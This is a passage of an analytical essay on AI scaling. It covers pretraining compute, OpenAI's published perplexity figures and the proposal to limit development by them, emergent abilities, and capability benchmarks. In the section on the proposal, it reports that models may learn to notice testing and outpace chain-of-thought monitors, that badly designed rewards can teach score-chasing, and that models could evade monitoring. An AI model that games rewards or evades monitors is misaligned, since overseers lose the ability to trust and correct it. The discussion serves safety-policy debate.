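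Sparse models also take much less compute to train than their total size suggests, because N in C ≈ 6ND counts only active parameters. Lockwood's technical notes, *mai 1*, list a trillion parameters for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, 35 billion of them active, and 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text. This comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations. A dense trillion-parameter model would need 29 times as many for the same text.

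Improvements in method can matter more than either kind of size. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft says that pretraining its next model was 4 to 12 times more efficient than pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro. The start-up Magic claims a much larger gain. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports matching DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. Both companies measured their own work, and Magic's headline comparison is on private code, which suits a company that builds coding tools. Even if the true gain is a fraction of what they claim, it would be worth more than the tenfold increase in parameters in the worked example, because it would lower the loss without raising the cost.

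### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Leading developers used to keep their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He thinks of a language model as a text compressor, since it doesn't need to store what it can predict, and argues that better compression is the main source of new capabilities.

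OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal codebase. The Hindustan Times describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki gives a few values in the text and shows the rest in a chart. Some of the others appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figure that Microsoft published a little later for one of its own models.

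| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 0.904 | 2.47 | IT之家 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | IT之家 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | IT之家 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Microsoft |
| An OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | OpenAI |
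| Where OpenAI expects the next major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | OpenAI |

The perplexities are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. If so, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range that OpenAI expects to reach next. These values can't be compared with those in the worked example, because code is much more predictable than the mixture of text used to fit that formula. That is why even GPT-3.5 has a lower loss here than the formula's minimum.

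Pachocki doesn't name the model at 0.76. It could be GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz describes as a huge leap from GPT-5.2, or the unreleased model below it on the chart. He also points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and he dates the improvement from GPT-5.3.

The flat stretch matches reports from the time. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites press reports that the leading developers were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some observers took such reports as a sign that scaling had stopped working. The 2026 figures suggest that it had not stopped permanently, though they also confirm that OpenAI's base models hardly improved by this measure for a long time.

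OpenAI attributes the sharp fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and partly to AI systems doing some of the research. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The essay doesn't give any parameter counts, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from larger models rather than better methods or more data.

### How far to trust the curve

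The test set contains only code, and better prediction of one company's code doesn't necessarily mean better prediction of history books or medical notes. Pachocki partly agrees. He says that code would be a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and that a comparison that includes them should use general text.

Private code is useful for testing, though, because public text ends up in training data, and a model that has memorised a passage will predict it well without being any better at predicting in general. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who called the internal codebase their best held-out data and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (its prediction error on the single store of all the company's code). They had apparently compared the codebase with other test sets and found it still useful.

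A fixed snapshot can make older models look somewhat worse than they were. If it contains code from 2025, for example, that code will use software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Newer models were trained on other people's code that uses the same libraries, and this alone would lower their loss. There is no evidence that this accounts for most of the improvement.

Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90. Another tokenizer cuts the same file into 250 longer tokens, and a second model predicts those with an average loss of 1.08. The total loss is 270 in both cases, so the second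 model predicts the file as well as the first, even though its average loss is 20% higher.

If the new tokenizer did use longer tokens on this code, the change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would partly explain the flat stretch. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Mowshowitz also reports that the set of held-out data is small, which OpenAI admits. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. A small set makes the exact values less certain. But OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the scores, and it's difficult to see how chance would produce a plateau of almost three years followed by a steep fall. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but allows that he could be. OpenAI could probably resolve this by publishing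 the same curve for a second, larger set of text.

Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because they use different tokenizers, training data and test sets. But it is possible when companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI.

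Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the file rather than by the number of tokens. In the example above, both models would score 0.39 bits per byte. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already uses this measure to compare base models on held-out code, general questions, science and mathematics, which partly addresses the objection about code.

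Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, for MAI-Base-2, which appears to be the Microsoft model tested here. So a model with nearly three times the parameters in the claim scores clearly better than GPT-4.5 on this test, but clearly worse than OpenAI's best.

Even with perfect measurements, nobody could say how much of the avoidable error an improvement removed, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own code. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, with each small gain reflecting a larger jump in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to refute, since he could interpret either a fast or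 a slow decline in error as rapid progress.

### The proposal to limit development by perplexity

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects such methods to work less well as models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and the models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. He says he doesn't know which new capabilities will appear in that range.

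He considers this urgent because AI may soon do much of the research on pretraining. He thinks many fundamental advances in quick succession are conceivable as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. In a separate statement, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says the condition for passing the first threshold should be about how well people can monitor the models.

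A limit on loss has an advantage over the more familiar limit on training compute, because it covers improvements from better methods as well as bigger machines. If Magic or Microsoft can reach the same loss with a small fraction of the operations, a compute limit will allow models it was meant to stop, and more of them each year. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this point in a personal capacity in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

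The proposal is still very incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki gave no value for the first limit and no date. He also did not specify what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

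Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. IT之家 reports that he published loss curves for successive Claude models and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that a limit on pretraining loss would not contain the risks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

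Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. For instance, a developer could leave some code out of the pretraining data to stay above the limit on a test made of code, then teach the model to program afterwards. He worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

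OpenAI never proposed perplexity as the only measure, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Pachocki lists as one of his metric's weaknesses that it doesn't count reasoning. But GPT-4.5 and o3 seem to show that a limit based mainly on loss would sometimes stop the wrong model. A more workable rule might treat a low loss as a reason to test a model more thoroughly.

### Data, cost and power

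Microsoft AI says in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June talk, that the scaling laws are holding and that developers will apply a thousand times more compute to leading models in the next few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, which suggests a slightly slower pace, since a thousandfold increase would take five years at that rate.

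If a developer used a thousand times as much compute as for the trillion-parameter model in the worked example, divided in the best proportions between size and data, the new model would have about 35 trillion parameters and learn from about 435 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, its loss would be 0.045 lower, hardly more than the reduction from the tenfold increase in size. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it shows how quickly the returns from scale alone diminish, as measured by loss.

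Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for the quality of the text and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They expected developers to have used the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is enough to train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, so a shortage of text isn't an obstacle to a model with one trillion.

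MAI-Thinking-1 supports this. In comments collected by the newsletter Latent Space, researchers who had read the model's technical report said Microsoft used no synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. If so, human writing was still enough to train a trillion-parameter model in 2026.

Beyond that size, synthetic data becomes more important. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each generation of models learns only from the output of the previous one, rare facts and phrasings disappear and quality collapses. Later work found that developers can avoid the collapse by keeping the original human text and adding synthetic data to it, which is much closer to what they do in practice. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it, as with programs and formal proofs, because developers can throw away the mistakes. Genewein and colleagues think that models may get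 past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. The scaling laws above don't cover that kind of training, because they describe models that learn by predicting human text.

The cost of pretraining a model with trillions of parameters is no longer remarkable for a large company. Exame reports that Microsoft trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors for 38 days. That is about 14.6 million processor-hours, or between $44 million and $58 million at an assumed price of $3 to $4 an hour. This estimate leaves out failed experiments, salaries, data and any training after pretraining, which together can cost far more than the final run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the full cost of developing a leading model in the billions and counts only five companies that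 have been able to spend that much.

Training a dense model with a trillion parameters on the recommended 20 trillion tokens would take much more compute, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer. Anthropic could presumably have afforded a dense model of that size, so it must have found better uses for the money.

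Power is likely to become a problem later than text, but it may be harder to get around. A rack of 72 GB200 processors draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so Microsoft's 16,000 processors would have needed about 27 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is within the capacity of an ordinary large data centre. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in 2025 that if the trend continues, the largest training runs will need more than four gigawatts by 2030, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that power would be the tightest constraint on scaling through 2030, ahead of chips and data. It still thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by then if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

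## How lower prediction error becomes general capability

A developer with enough chips, text and power can keep lowering a model's loss. But loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and the claim is about a system that can outthink people. There is a theoretical argument that good prediction requires general ability, and there is now a fairly long record of how the two have been related in practice.

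### The argument from compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Anyone with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly. The size of the compressed file is therefore the model's total loss on the text, apart from a change of units.

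Compressing a file means finding regularities in it. Suppose a file contains a million sums like 3,417 + 2,288 = 5,705. A program that has memorised some common sums saves a little space, but one that can add saves nearly all the space the answers take up, because it gives every correct digit a probability close to 1. Human writing contains arithmetic, court judgments, chess games and bug reports, and a good enough compressor could exploit whatever process produced each of them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the example of a detective novel, in which a reader has to have followed the plot to predict the name that comes after "the murderer is".

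Predicting human text perfectly would in places require more than human ability, so the writers' skill doesn't limit the model's ability either. If a textbook prints a large number followed by its two prime factors, the author probably picked the factors first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the text gets the product first and would have to factor it, which is much harder. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 with similar examples.

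Some experiments support the link. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress images and recorded speech. It reduced image patches to 43% of their original size and speech to 16%, compared with 59% for PNG and 30% for FLAC, the standard formats for images and audio. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which is enormous. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public language models and found a correlation of about −0.95 between the bits a model needed per character and its average benchmark score.

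### What the argument leaves unproved

The argument is about an ideal compressor, and no actual model is close to one. Training lowers a real model's loss by whatever means it happens to find, and it is hard to tell what those were from the average loss over all tokens. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 0.05 to giving them 0.8, its reasoning has improved hugely, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.003. The model could lower its loss as much by getting slightly better at guessing punctuation.

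A model can also predict well without finding the rule that generated its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and the law of gravity implied by its answers made no physical sense. It had apparently learned patterns that worked for the orbits instead of Newton's law. The model was small and its training data narrow, so a model trained on all of physics might do better, but the result shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the kind of understanding the argument needs.

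A model may not be able to use everything it has learned. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki distinguishes creating "latent" capabilities in pretraining from drawing them out later by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If this is right, loss measures a model's latent capability, and we need a separate measurement of how much of that capability the model can use.

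Pachocki supports the compression view by pointing to the abilities that appeared in successive models as loss fell. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written-out reasoning. The abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he calls transformative appeared below a loss of 0.8. Mowshowitz accepts that abilities improved as loss fell, but doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time. To check, OpenAI could take two models with different losses, train them identically from then on, and test them on the same open problems, but it has not published such a comparison.

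### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance until, past a certain size, performance rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it.

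"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the paper that made emergence famous, includes short arithmetic problems as an example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the same thing happened at 68 billion. So even this paper doesn't support the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size, let alone that general ability does.

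Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the improvement became gradual. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough metric.

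Suppose a task has n steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of finishing the task is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Length it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
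| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Someone who tests only 100-step tasks would see almost no success until the accuracy per step passed about 95%, then a rapid rise, even though accuracy on single steps had improved steadily throughout. The last column shows that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, so small gains in accuracy near 100% make much longer tasks possible.

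The example is consistent with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reports that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for any single step. But the assumption that mistakes are independent is too simple. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a long, easy calculation and the full plan for doing it, so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the calculation went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier ones were in their context. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect. A real agent may also do better than pⁿ, because it can check its work and fix mistakes.

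Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that a jump in a score doesn't prove a jump inside the model. But I would not conclude, as some people did, that surprises are an illusion. For a person who needs a working program, the all-or-nothing metric is the one that matters. And smooth progress helps with forecasting only if someone identified the steps beforehand and measured them in smaller models.

Later work suggests that the metric isn't the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under a metric that gives partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the skill and others failed, with few in between, and increasing the network size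 mainly raised the share of runs that succeeded. Since developers train a large model only once, the skill would seem to them to appear suddenly even if the odds of learning it rose gradually with size.

OpenAI's 2026 figures do little to settle the dispute. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that particular capabilities would appear at particular losses, and Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. The burst of solved mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 could be a real discontinuity. It could equally be the effect shown in the table above, since a proof either holds or doesn't. Partial-credit scores for the earlier models would help distinguish these explanations.

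### Epoch's capability index

On any single benchmark, progress looks abrupt and then seems to stop, because models soon score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Few models have scores on all of them, but enough have scores on overlapping sets for Epoch to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others.

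The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the statistical model learns a capability C for each AI model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A third number, α, describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope α is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one twenty points above should score 88%. If α is 0.3, ten points are enough for 95%. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark. Where the curve is steep, a modest rise in the index can take a model from failing a test to nearly completing it, which is the kind of jump at issue in the dispute over emergence.

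Epoch AI set its capability scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it and GPT-5.6 Sol four. By late November, the top score was 173. Epoch calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

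Points on the index, like IQ points, are not units of a measured quantity, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be the same size as the step from 160 to 170. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee splits the index by subject and gets 170 for Astra in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Because developers train for benchmarks, the index also partly measures their effort to raise it.

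### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch. Their answers can be checked by computer and are very hard to guess. Tier 4, the hardest part, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% in September 2026. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gives Epoch's own figure as 97.6%. It also says that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

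The two scores come from different versions of FrontierMath. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Some of the early failures may have been due to flawed questions, but these can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. The test can no longer distinguish a model that barely reaches this level from one far above it.

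The ARC-AGI tests were designed to resist the kind of preparation that helps with mathematics. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows how a hidden rule changes a few coloured grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. At launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored a few per cent, though at least two people had solved each puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%.

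ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans can solve every game, while the best model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

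In September GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day: 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on the higher-scoring run, Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions on average. It also reports ARC Prize's view that closed, predictable puzzle worlds don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

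Astra had the same parameters in both runs, so the 37-point gap shows that the score depends on more than the model. One interpretation is that the standard harness handicapped a capable system. Another is that deciding what to remember is part of the ability under test, and OpenAI's software did some of it for the model. Either way, more than a third of the final score depended on something other than pretraining.

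### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is meant to express a model's capability in a unit people understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish much faster than the person did.

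METR (2026) puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The best models' horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. By the earlier table, halving the error rate per step is enough to double the horizon, so this rapid growth is compatible with fairly ordinary progress in reliability.

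These estimates are imprecise. The likely range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to just over twelve. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. In March, a correction to the curve-fitting lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

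The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. The task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% is well defined only if the model fails a good number of longer tasks. If it passes almost everything, two or three failures, perhaps due to a badly written task, determine whether the estimate is twenty hours or two hundred. METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that the expanded suite was nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

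Some critics think the horizons were misleading well before this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam blames the way benchmarks are built, since tasks that a computer can mark are usually tidier than real work.

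This is probably the best evidence available that the tests overstate what the models can do, and it comes from a company with no obvious reason to understate its product's ability. One weakness is that staff give the models harder and vaguer tasks as they improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if ability were rising fast. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has published less.

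### Setting the index beside the loss

The report card shows steep gains on every test that isn't already saturated. OpenAI's loss figures and the capability index allow a rough estimate of how much of that rise comes from better pretraining. The table also includes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents alongside both companies' losses. The individual values come from IT之家.

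| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 126 | — |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | — | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 143 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 138 | 137 |
| GPT-5.2 | About the same as GPT-4 | 152 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.82 | 162 | — |

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 26 points. (The highest score in Epoch AI's table was then 154, for Gemini 3 Pro.) Across GPT-4o, o1 and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss differed by 0.002. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

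Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had special training in reasoning, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its index score was 10 points higher. Better prediction made the model more capable, but by less than reasoning training had done for o1. This ratio is not a reliable way to predict the gain from further reductions in loss. At 10 points for every 0.028, going from 0.90 to 0.76 would add 50 points, more than the whole rise in the frontier from GPT-4 to November 2026.

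Both measures improved faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's score on the index rose by 14 points in the nine months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 19 a year, which is about twice the rate of 9 or 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

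Three explanations for the mismatch fit the published figures. The index may understate recent gains because models already score near the maximum on so many of its benchmarks. Post-training may take a year or more to draw out a better base model's capabilities, as it did with GPT-4. Or post-training may have contributed less in 2026 than before, with pretraining making up the difference. If the second explanation is right, large gains are still to come from existing models.

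Anthropic's data show the same trend as OpenAI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Claude models in Kaplan's charts. The latest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated its recent progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research on AI, which would mean that some of the progress came from neither scale nor human ingenuity.

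### Compute, method and size

Both scale and better methods lower a model's loss, so a falling loss doesn't prove that scale was responsible. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI's 2026 drop has a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, compute and methods improved together, and the chart can't separate their effects. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would do much to settle the question.

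Some gains in capability clearly did not come from more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 12 points higher on the index. According to Epoch, OpenAI got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, said that some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. If the two figures count the same stages of training, Anthropic built considerably better models a year later with less than a fifth of the compute.

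Researchers summarise such gains as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result shrinks each year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves about every eight months. That is nearly threefold a year, with a range from just under twofold to a little over fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies the idea to capability scores and gets results consistent with earlier work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in early 2025. Estimates based on how little compute later models need to match earlier ones can exceed tenfold, but they partly reflect how inefficient some of the earlier models were. Grok 3, for example, used a great deal of compute for its ability, so its efficiency is easier to improve on than that of the most efficient model of the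 day.

The share of progress credited to better methods rather than more compute depends on how fast efficiency is estimated to have grown. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold, and methods account for about 44% of it on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold, they account for 62%. I'd put little weight on either percentage, because the two factors aren't independent. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) re-ran the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain less than a hundredfold gain, although the usual estimate for the period is 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get bigger, above all the switch to transformers, so those changes would have helped much less without the growth in compute.

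Reasoning training should be counted separately because pretraining loss doesn't measure its effect. The growth rates of 14 points a year with it and 6 without suggest that it accounts for more than half of the recent rise. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because after 2024 the leading developers put their best base models and most of their effort into reasoning, so pretraining might have achieved more than 6 points a year with the same effort.

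Of these, parameter count is the hardest to credit with improving capability on its own. It is missing from both companies' loss charts, and the Kimi K2 series gained about ten points on the index with its size unchanged. Du and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and comparing them at equal loss. The models did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. Nobody has repeated the experiment near a trillion parameters, but if the result holds there, size helps a model only by lowering its loss, and a smaller model that reaches the same loss with more text or better methods should be just as capable.

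## Reasoning at the time of use, and how fast it can run

Pretraining loss measures what a model has learned before anyone uses it. The claim also depends on how well the model can reason about a new problem before the situation changes. Longer reasoning usually makes a model more accurate and always makes it slower, so how much a fast model can do depends on how much accuracy it gains from each extra second of reasoning.

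### How developers train a model to reason

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give the answer to 47 × 36 at once, it must do the whole multiplication in one pass through its layers. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can read those results back and only has to add them. This written working is called a chain of thought, and it lets a model do more calculation on a harder problem.

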